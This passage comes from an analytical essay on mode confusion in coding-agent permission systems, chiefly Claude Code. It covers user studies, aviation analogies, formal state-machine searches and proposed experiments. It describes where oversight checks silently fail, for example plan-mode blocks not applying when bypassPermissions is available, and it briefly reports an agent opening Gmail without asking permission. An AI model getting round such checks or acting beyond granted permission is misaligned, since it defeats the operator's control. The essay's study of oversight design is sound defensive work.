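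Claude Cowork's request for permission to delete files gave the impression that starting a new task would revoke the permission. The new task started without it, but the old task kept it and could use it again if the user went back. The researchers found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. The agent opened Gmail there without asking permission, although it needed permission to do so outside the remote browser.

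Codex was more transparent. Its automatic review had a visible setting that was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off again at any time. But the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not have a model review shell commands while personally approving emails.

The researchers themselves may be the best-documented case of confusion here. They chose "Needs approval", recorded what happened, and described the result as unexpected, which meets all three parts of the standard. Theirs was the kind of mode confusion in which the operator knows the setting but is wrong about what it does. However, it happened in a chatbot and concerned a harmless draft. Two security researchers checking every setting were also far more likely than an ordinary user to notice the missing prompt. These products may have changed since July, so the case shows that such confusion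 can happen but does not show that today's users will experience it.

### Confidence without protection

Yan studied users directly, but the 113 participants were US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

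Each participant used one of three permission designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and sent the others to the participant. In the third, participants set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked |
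|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Write rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer than people asked to approve every action and about 14 points fewer than people with model review, though the second difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules themselves let little through, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but participants then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted.

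More than half of the rule-writing group joined in a later recruitment round for that group alone, which weakens the comparison. But the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the 94 people Yan assigned at random. The approval rates are harder to compare because people in the rule-writing group saw prompts only for actions that their own rules sent to them.

Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, so this feeling was a poor indicator of how much they blocked. This is a reason to be cautious about the claims of full understanding made by 73.0% of practitioners, although programmers may judge their own tools better than the public judges an unfamiliar simulation.

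The experiment didn't test for mode confusion. Each participant used one design throughout, so there was no mode to lose track of, and nobody had to predict what the assistant would do next. The experiment is also weak evidence about Claude Code's auto mode, because its reviewing model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participant, whereas Claude Code's classifier blocks actions itself.

### Whether habitual approval matters more

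Mode confusion may be a minor problem compared with approving prompts out of habit. If a developer would have approved a push to the main branch without reading the prompt, it hardly matters that they wrongly expected a prompt to appear.

People who make this argument often mention that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic published that figure in its account of how it built auto mode, without saying how many users or prompts it counted, or when. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of 97%, again without a sample or a method. The two figures may measure different things, so the rise doesn't show that people have become less careful.

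A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, and 30 of the requests deserve a refusal. A developer who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 will approve 97%. A developer who refuses 30 at random will also approve 97%, but will let through about 29 of the 30 bad requests. To distinguish these developers, we need to know which requests deserved a refusal, and neither figure includes that.

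Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of permission requests, which suggests that people do push back on some dialogs. The gap could exist even if users read both with equal care, because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a better one, and a plan to rewrite a date parser contains much more to disagree with than a request to run the parser's test.

Yan's participants paid attention to what they were approving. When they had to decide on every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. But these participants saw only 18 prompts, probably too few for a habit to form.

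Someone who approves everything may still supervise the agent in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that in Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works.

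Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of habitual approval, because the testers should have refused every planted command. They refused only 13.6% of them, and a smaller share after many prompts. Mode confusion is unlikely to explain this, since the testers had a prompt in front of them when they approved the commands. So there is direct evidence that people using coding agents approve dangerous commands, but almost none that they mistake one mode for another.

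Nobody has counted mode errors, so we don't know which problem is more common. How much protection an operator loses also depends on which modes they confuse. A developer who mistakes auto mode for Manual loses a prompt they might have approved anyway and still has the classifier, while one who mistakes bypassPermissions for Manual loses almost every check. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions. Many of these operators presumably chose it for that session, but some may have put it in a settings file months ago, and there is no published figure for how many remember doing so.

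The two problems can also cause each other. A developer who approves a prompt by reflex while auto mode is paused may not realise that auto mode has resumed. Conversely, a developer who wrongly believes that Claude Code will ask before doing anything risky may feel safe approving prompts without reading them.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test both explanations by borrowing from the cockpit studies and Anthropic's experiment. They would recruit people who already use a coding agent, give each a disposable copy of a project, and have them do ordinary tasks for two or three hours.

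The researchers would show some participants many permission prompts before the critical moment and others only a few. Separately, they would keep the mode the same for some participants, change it with an announcement for others, and change it without one for the rest. The changes should be ones the product could plausibly make by itself, such as auto mode resuming after a pause, and they should have real effects, unlike the false labels in the 747 study.

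At a few unpredictable moments, the screen would go blank and the participant would say which mode the agent was in and whether, if it tried to push to the main branch at that point, it would ask the participant, go ahead, send the command to a classifier or refuse. The session would then resume and the agent would appear to attempt the push, but the software would intercept the command so that nothing harmful could run.

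| Names the mode | Predicts what will happen | What the participant does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly | Wrongly | Waits for a prompt that never comes | Lost track of the mode |
| Correctly | Wrongly | Waits for a prompt that never comes | Misunderstood the mode |
| Correctly | Correctly: a prompt | Approves the push without reading | Habitual approval |
| Correctly | Correctly: no prompt | Lets it run | Accepted the risk |

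If habit is the main problem, participants who have seen more prompts should approve more bad commands, even when they can name the mode. If participants are losing track of the mode, they should give more wrong answers after unannounced changes than after announced ones. If they misunderstand what the mode does, announcements should make little difference, and they would need a better explanation or a simpler mode.

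The main difficulty is that the questions would teach participants to check the status bar. One group should therefore get no questions until the end, so that researchers can see whether questioning made the others more careful. Researchers would also have to record what participants do, because people can answer correctly without using what they know, like the pilots who knew how the autothrottle worked but didn't apply that knowledge when they needed it.

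The experiment could also compare displays, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) did. In that study, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions with one of four interfaces, two of which presented the same facts in different arrangements. The study was designed to measure comprehension separately from the decisions. A mode experiment could likewise show half its participants "auto mode on" and the other half "classifier checks commands".

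A small study could show whether the problem is common, but not measure its rate precisely. For example, if 10 of 100 participants named the wrong mode, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%.

A company that makes a coding agent could get a rough answer sooner, because its software already records which mode each session is in. The company could occasionally hide the status bar, ask a developer "Will the agent ask you before it runs its next shell command?" and compare the answer with the current settings. People who answer may be unusually attentive, so the result would probably underestimate the confusion. But the mistakes would come from people doing their own work, in modes they or their employers had chosen.

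## Searching a permission design for possible confusion

Engineers can look for some kinds of confusion earlier and with less effort than they could through an experiment with developers, which needs a working product and hours of participants' time. They write down how the machine behaves and how an operator might think it behaves, then search for events after which the two descriptions no longer match.

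### The altitude that failed to capture

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) writes both descriptions as state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program feeds both machines the same events in every possible order and prints the sequence that led to the first disagreement. A test pilot in a simulator behaves more like a real pilot than a few lines of code do, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

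His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated two-hour trips. One crew, flying level at 2,100 feet, received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target. This armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the selected altitude. The aircraft climbed in Vertical Speed mode, and at 4,000 feet the captain switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed.

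Three seconds later, as the aircraft neared its target altitude, the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode by itself. This disarmed altitude capture, since the levelling-off had begun. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to climb faster, which put the autopilot back in Vertical Speed with nothing armed to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its target. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

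Rushby's machine has two variables, the vertical mode and whether capture is armed. His pilot's model has one, whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. The pilot expects this to stay true from the moment of arming until the aircraft arrives, unless the pilot cancels it. The two descriptions agree as long as:

pilot expects a stop = capture is armed **or** the autopilot is levelling off

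| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical Speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical Speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects Vertical Speed | Vertical Speed | No | Yes |

The descriptions still agree in the third row, because the aircraft is levelling off. They disagree in the fourth row, which is what happened to the captain. The program found the sequence in 0.24 seconds.

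Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this problem by examining a specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude and begins to hold it. Rushby made that change, searched again and found a new disagreement. If the pilot pressed Altitude Hold during the climb, capture was disarmed, which the pilot did not expect. He changed Altitude Hold so that it only suspended capture. The next search found that if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel capture after the aircraft had begun levelling off, the aircraft levelled off anyway.

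Rushby's last repair makes the button do nothing while the aircraft is levelling off. The search then found no disagreement in any of the seven states the model could reach. However, his code also leaves the pilot's expectation unchanged when the button is pressed during this period, which assumes the pilot knows it has no effect. A pilot who pressed it to cancel the capture would still be surprised.

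Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, by adding an event that reverses the pilot's belief at random. When the model included a light showing whether capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before every action, the pilot's expectation was correct after every action. The 747 pilots in the eye-tracking study often didn't check, so this result is evidence only about the light. Rushby warns that he doesn't know whether his model matches the real autopilot, because he built it only to explain the method.

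### Every way into Roll mode

A search can also list every way into a mode, without a model of the operator. Joshi and colleagues did this for Roll mode in their flight guidance system. Pilots never select Roll directly. The system enters it by default when the active lateral mode is deselected, so there are many ways into it.

The researchers began with 19 known routes and checked whether each one led to Roll. Several had exceptions. For example, pressing the Flight Level Change switch while the mode display is off normally activates Roll, but pressing the heading switch at the same moment activates Heading mode instead. After correcting the list, they used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to try to prove that no other route existed. The proof failed, and the cases that could not be ruled out revealed two more routes, for a total of 21.

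Joshi and colleagues say none of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had still been unable to list them all. In ordinary verification, engineers state something they believe is true and treat a failed proof as a fault to correct. Here the researchers stated something that was probably false in order to learn from the failed proof, a method they call exploration.

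Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, had already used the technique to look for indirect mode changes. They tested the claim that the mode never changed without input from the crew. In one of the cases where the claim failed, the aircraft flew too fast while the guidance display was off, and the display came on with Roll and Pitch active.

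Joshi and colleagues also looked for hidden modes, which are conditions that change how the system responds but that the operator can't see. They found one in the flight director switch. Pressing it can either remove the mode names or leave them, depending on whether the copilot's flight director is on, and only the copilot's display shows whether it is. They thought this was probably not an important source of confusion, but a similar condition matters more in Claude Code.

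### A small model of Claude Code

Nobody outside Anthropic has a formal specification of Claude Code's permission modes, but Anthropic's documentation of 24 November 2026 is detailed enough to build a small model of them with three variables: the current mode, whether a plan is waiting for approval, and whether bypassPermissions is available. The model below covers an interactive terminal session with auto mode available, the default settings for planning and no added rules. It leaves out dontAsk. The documentation describes bypass permissions as "enabled" in some places and "available" in others, and the model treats these as the same condition.

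A plan prompt can be open only in plan mode, and bypassPermissions can be active only where it is available. That leaves 11 possible states, five where bypassPermissions is unavailable and six where it is available, which is few enough to search by hand.

| State | Event | Result, bypass unavailable | Result, bypass available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shift+Tab | acceptEdits | acceptEdits |
| acceptEdits | Shift+Tab | plan | plan |
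| plan, no prompt | Shift+Tab | auto | bypassPermissions |
| bypassPermissions | Shift+Tab | Cannot occur | auto |
| auto | Shift+Tab | Manual | Manual |
| Manual or acceptEdits, command prompt open | "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | auto; command runs | auto; command runs |
| plan, no prompt | Agent finishes a plan | plan, prompt open | plan, prompt open |
| plan, no prompt | Agent tries to edit source code | plan; Claude Code blocks the edit | plan; edit runs |
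| plan, prompt open | "No, keep planning" | plan, no prompt | plan, no prompt |
| plan, prompt open | Approval without manual checks | auto; work starts | bypassPermissions; work starts |
| plan, prompt open | Approval with manual checks | Manual; work starts | Manual; work starts |
| plan, prompt open | Shift+Tab | Mode unspecified; work starts | Mode unspecified; work starts |

The last row has a gap because Anthropic states that Shift+Tab approves the plan, but not which of the two approvals it selects. Anyone who extended the model would meet other gaps in the same documentation:

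- whether a session stays in plan mode if the developer entered it by putting `/plan` before a single request and then never approves a plan;
- which mode a session enters when an administrator turns off auto mode while it is running;
- what happens if the operator refuses the prompted action, or presses Shift+Tab, while auto mode is paused;
- where Shift+Tab leads from dontAsk.

The program must do something in each of these cases, so the gaps are in the description. Finding them is still useful, because a developer who reads the documentation carefully will have to guess what the program does in those cases.

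### Two sequences that end in disagreement

Suppose a developer believes that Shift+Tab only changes the mode and that plan mode always blocks edits. Both beliefs are plausible because they are usually right. The developer has never thought about whether bypassPermissions is available.

The first sequence needs no unusual settings:

| Event | Claude Code | What the developer expects |
|---|---|---|
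| Session starts in plan mode | plan | plan |
| Agent finishes its plan | plan, prompt open | plan, prompt open |
| Developer presses Shift+Tab | Plan approved, agent starts editing, mode unspecified | auto, plan not approved, agent waits |

If the key selects the approval that uses auto mode, both columns end in auto mode, so a search that compared only the modes would find nothing wrong. The search also has to compare whether the agent has been told to start work, which is what the developer would care about.

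The second sequence is shorter:

| Event | Claude Code | What the developer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts in plan mode with bypassPermissions available | plan | plan |
| Agent tries to edit the date parser | Edit runs | Claude Code blocks the edit |

The modes match here too. Checking the display before every action, as Rushby's forgetful pilot does, would not help this time, because the status bar doesn't show whether the blocks apply. The availability of bypassPermissions is a hidden mode in Joshi and colleagues' sense, at least until the developer cycles past plan mode and sees it appear.

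The developer's model disagrees with the program in two more places because it lacks this variable. When bypassPermissions is available, pressing Shift+Tab in plan mode leads to a different mode than it otherwise would, and so does approving a plan without manual checks. These cases are easier to catch because the status bar or the label on the prompt shows the difference. A single line in the status bar could supply the missing fact behind all three disagreements.

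The right repair also depends on why the developer was wrong. Bredereke and Lankenau, who worked on a robotic wheelchair that shares control with its user, distinguish three causes in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002): the user observes the system wrongly, knows the wrong rules, or knows the rules but simplifies them badly. If a developer pressed Shift+Tab an instant after the plan prompt appeared, they observed the system wrongly. If they had read about the exception to plan mode but remembered only that plan mode is the safe one, they simplified the rules badly. The search produces the same sequence in either case, so it can't identify the cause.

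### Routes into auto mode

Auto mode suits the kind of search Joshi and colleagues made because it is the usual starting mode and sessions can enter it in several ways. The table lists the routes Anthropic documents for a new terminal session, leaving out subagents and resumed sessions. In a direct command, the operator requests only the mode. A combined choice pairs the mode with another decision in a label the operator can read. In an automatic transition, the person at the keyboard hasn't chosen the mode.

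| Route into auto mode | Type |
|---|---|
| Starting Claude Code with `--permission-mode auto` | Direct command |
| Choosing auto in one's own settings file | Direct command, given in advance |
| Accepting a one-time offer to change the starting mode to auto | Direct command, given in advance |
| Pressing Shift+Tab in plan mode or bypassPermissions | Direct command |
| Approving a plan with "Yes, and use auto mode" | Combined choice |
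| Approving a shell command with "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Combined choice |
| Starting a session when no setting chooses a mode | Automatic transition |
| Starting a session when an administrator's setting chooses auto | Automatic transition |
| Approving an action while auto mode is paused | Automatic transition |
| Pressing Shift+Tab while a plan prompt is open | Unspecified, because the key may select either approval |

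Some of these classifications are debatable. Resuming after a pause would be a combined choice if the prompt stated that approval restores auto mode. Pressing Shift+Tab is a direct command only when the developer knows which mode comes next. A developer who presses it twice in acceptEdits, hoping to return to Manual, gets auto mode instead if bypassPermissions is unavailable.

Options listed next to the combined choices can affect more than the mode. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the options can include "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", which saves a rule for future sessions. A developer who picks the wrong one of two adjacent options may therefore change either the mode of this session or the permissions of later ones. The small model has no variable for saved rules, so searching it would not reveal the second mistake.

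Like the 19 routes that Joshi and colleagues started with, this list comes from reading and is not guaranteed to be complete. Anthropic's engineers have the source code, so they could check the list by stating that a session enters auto mode only by the listed routes and having a tool search for a counterexample.

### Assumptions behind the search

A disagreement shows that confusion is possible, but not that it is common. The second sequence requires a session that starts in bypassPermissions, as a quarter of interactive sessions do by Anthropic's count. We don't know how many developers in those sessions switch to plan mode, how many rely on its blocks, or how often the model tries to edit despite being told not to.

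The developer's beliefs are also an assumption. Rushby bases his assumptions on what a pilot could plausibly think, and suggests that training materials and human-factors specialists can supply others. This is reasonable for finding weak points in a design, but the result should not be reported as a finding about developers, because one can make any design look confusing by assuming an ignorant enough operator. The experiment described in the previous section could supply better models of what developers believe, since its participants would say what they expected to happen next.

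The documentation may not match the program either. Rushby deliberately let his model do physically impossible things, such as arriving at an altitude before getting near it. Such extra behaviour can produce false alarms, which an engineer can dismiss, but it can't hide a real disagreement of the sort he was looking for. A missing transition can, and user documentation is likely to omit some. The Shift+Tab sequence takes a minute to try on a disposable project. The other sequence is harder to test, because the agent may follow its instructions and never attempt the edit.

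The classifier's decisions vary, so the model must allow more than one result when the agent tries to push in auto mode. The push may run, or the classifier may block it and Claude Code will notify the operator. If the classifier gives no usable answer, for example because Claude Code can't interpret its response, Claude Code blocks the action without the usual notification and doesn't add it to the list of recently blocked actions.

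Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, avoiding mode confusion requires that the machine, as the user perceives it, never do something the user's model rules out and never refuse something the model requires. A developer who expects the classifier either to allow or to block a push is therefore not confused by either result. But the user has to keep every possibility in mind until something shows which one occurred. If 20 actions could each go two ways and nothing revealed the results, there would be more than a million possible histories.

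Under this definition, a developer who thinks that anything might happen can never be confused, but can't supervise the agent either. To be useful, the search has to test expectations that people would act on, such as "the classifier will stop any push that contains a password". Even then, it can show only that the classifier might miss one, which was already known. Estimating how often it does requires tests like the ones Apollo Research ran.

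### Causes outside the program

A search of this kind starts with a person who already holds a mistaken belief and a program that already has a misleading rule. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that looks for earlier causes. The method adapts STPA, the general hazard analysis technique of Leveson, who co-wrote the paper. It treats organisations and safety culture as parts of the system, along with people and software. The paper demonstrates the method on the Boeing 777 autopilot.

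*The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft* (Basnight, 2025) applies STPA to aircraft whose rotors tilt to switch between vertical and forward flight. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst uses this to identify control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and then works out how each could happen.

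In the diagram that Basnight takes from Bishop and colleagues, the human learns about the aircraft both directly and through the automation. The automation's picture of the situation is based on its sensors, the human's inputs and its earlier actions. Either the human's picture or the automation's can be wrong. Rushby's comparison takes the machine's behaviour as given and tests only whether the pilot has understood it.

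One of Basnight's cases shows why the wider view helps. In December 2000, a V-22 Osprey developed a leak in a hydraulic line, and the crew pressed a reset button to clear the warnings. Each press made the flight computer reset the angle of the rotor blades and change the thrust. The crew pressed it nine times, and the aircraft crashed from 1,600 feet. Basnight writes that the aircraft became uncontrollable "despite what their training manuals advised", which suggests the manuals presented the button as a remedy. A state-machine search could have found that the button did something the crew didn't expect, but it could not have explained how the expectation got into the manual.

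For Claude Code, the method might start with an unsafe action, such as leaving an agent alone in plan mode when the blocks don't apply. The developer may not know the rule. A colleague may have written the team's launch script with the option that makes bypassPermissions available, then left the company. The team may also judge developers by how quickly they finish, which could discourage them from reading release notes. Examining sequences of key presses would not reveal either of the last two causes.

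Hazard analysis is broader than model checking, but it doesn't guarantee completeness. An analyst has to think of the launch script, while a model checker tries every sequence, including those nobody has thought of. Hazard analysis is better for deciding which disagreements deserve attention, because it starts from losses. An unexpected prompt, for example, usually causes only a short delay.

### Repairing Shift+Tab and checking again

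Suppose Anthropic adopted the repair proposed earlier and made Shift+Tab leave plan mode without approving anything, even with the plan prompt open. In the transition table, only the last row changes:

| State | Event | Result, bypass unavailable | Result, bypass available |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan, prompt open | Shift+Tab | auto; plan not approved | bypassPermissions; plan not approved |

In the first sequence, the developer now presses Shift+Tab and gets auto mode with the agent waiting, as expected. The disagreement and one of the gaps in the documentation are gone.

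As with Rushby's repairs, searching again finds another problem. Where bypassPermissions is available, the key now takes this developer to that mode when they expected auto. A second developer, who had read that Shift+Tab approves plans, would press it to approve one and wait for work that never started. That is less harmful than an unwanted edit, so the change still looks worthwhile. Anthropic could address the first case by moving bypassPermissions to the end of the cycle, after auto, although a developer who pressed the key once too often could still reach it.

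A check like this goes out of date when the table does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, when auto mode appeared as a preview in March 2026, developers had to start the program with `--enable-auto-mode` before Shift+Tab could reach it. In May, Anthropic made auto mode available on the Pro plan and added it to that plan's Shift+Tab cycle. A Pro subscriber who learned in April that one press took them from plan mode back to Manual would presumably have landed in auto mode with the same press by June. The option to switch modes from a command prompt came later and added a row to the table.

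New versions come out about once a day, so repeating the search by hand for every release would be impractical. Rushby found that changing a model and rerunning the model checker took minutes. Keeping the model accurate would take more work, which Anthropic could reduce by generating the model from the code that handles the modes.

Frequent updates do make the operator's model easier to specify, because an operator's outdated beliefs often match an earlier version of the program. Rushby suggests checking a pilot's model of the Airbus A320 against the A340 to find what pilots should be taught when they change aircraft. Anthropic could similarly use last month's version as the developer's model and this month's as the machine. For the Enterprise developer described earlier, whose sessions began starting in auto mode after an update, the two would differ from the start of the session, before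 the developer pressed any key.
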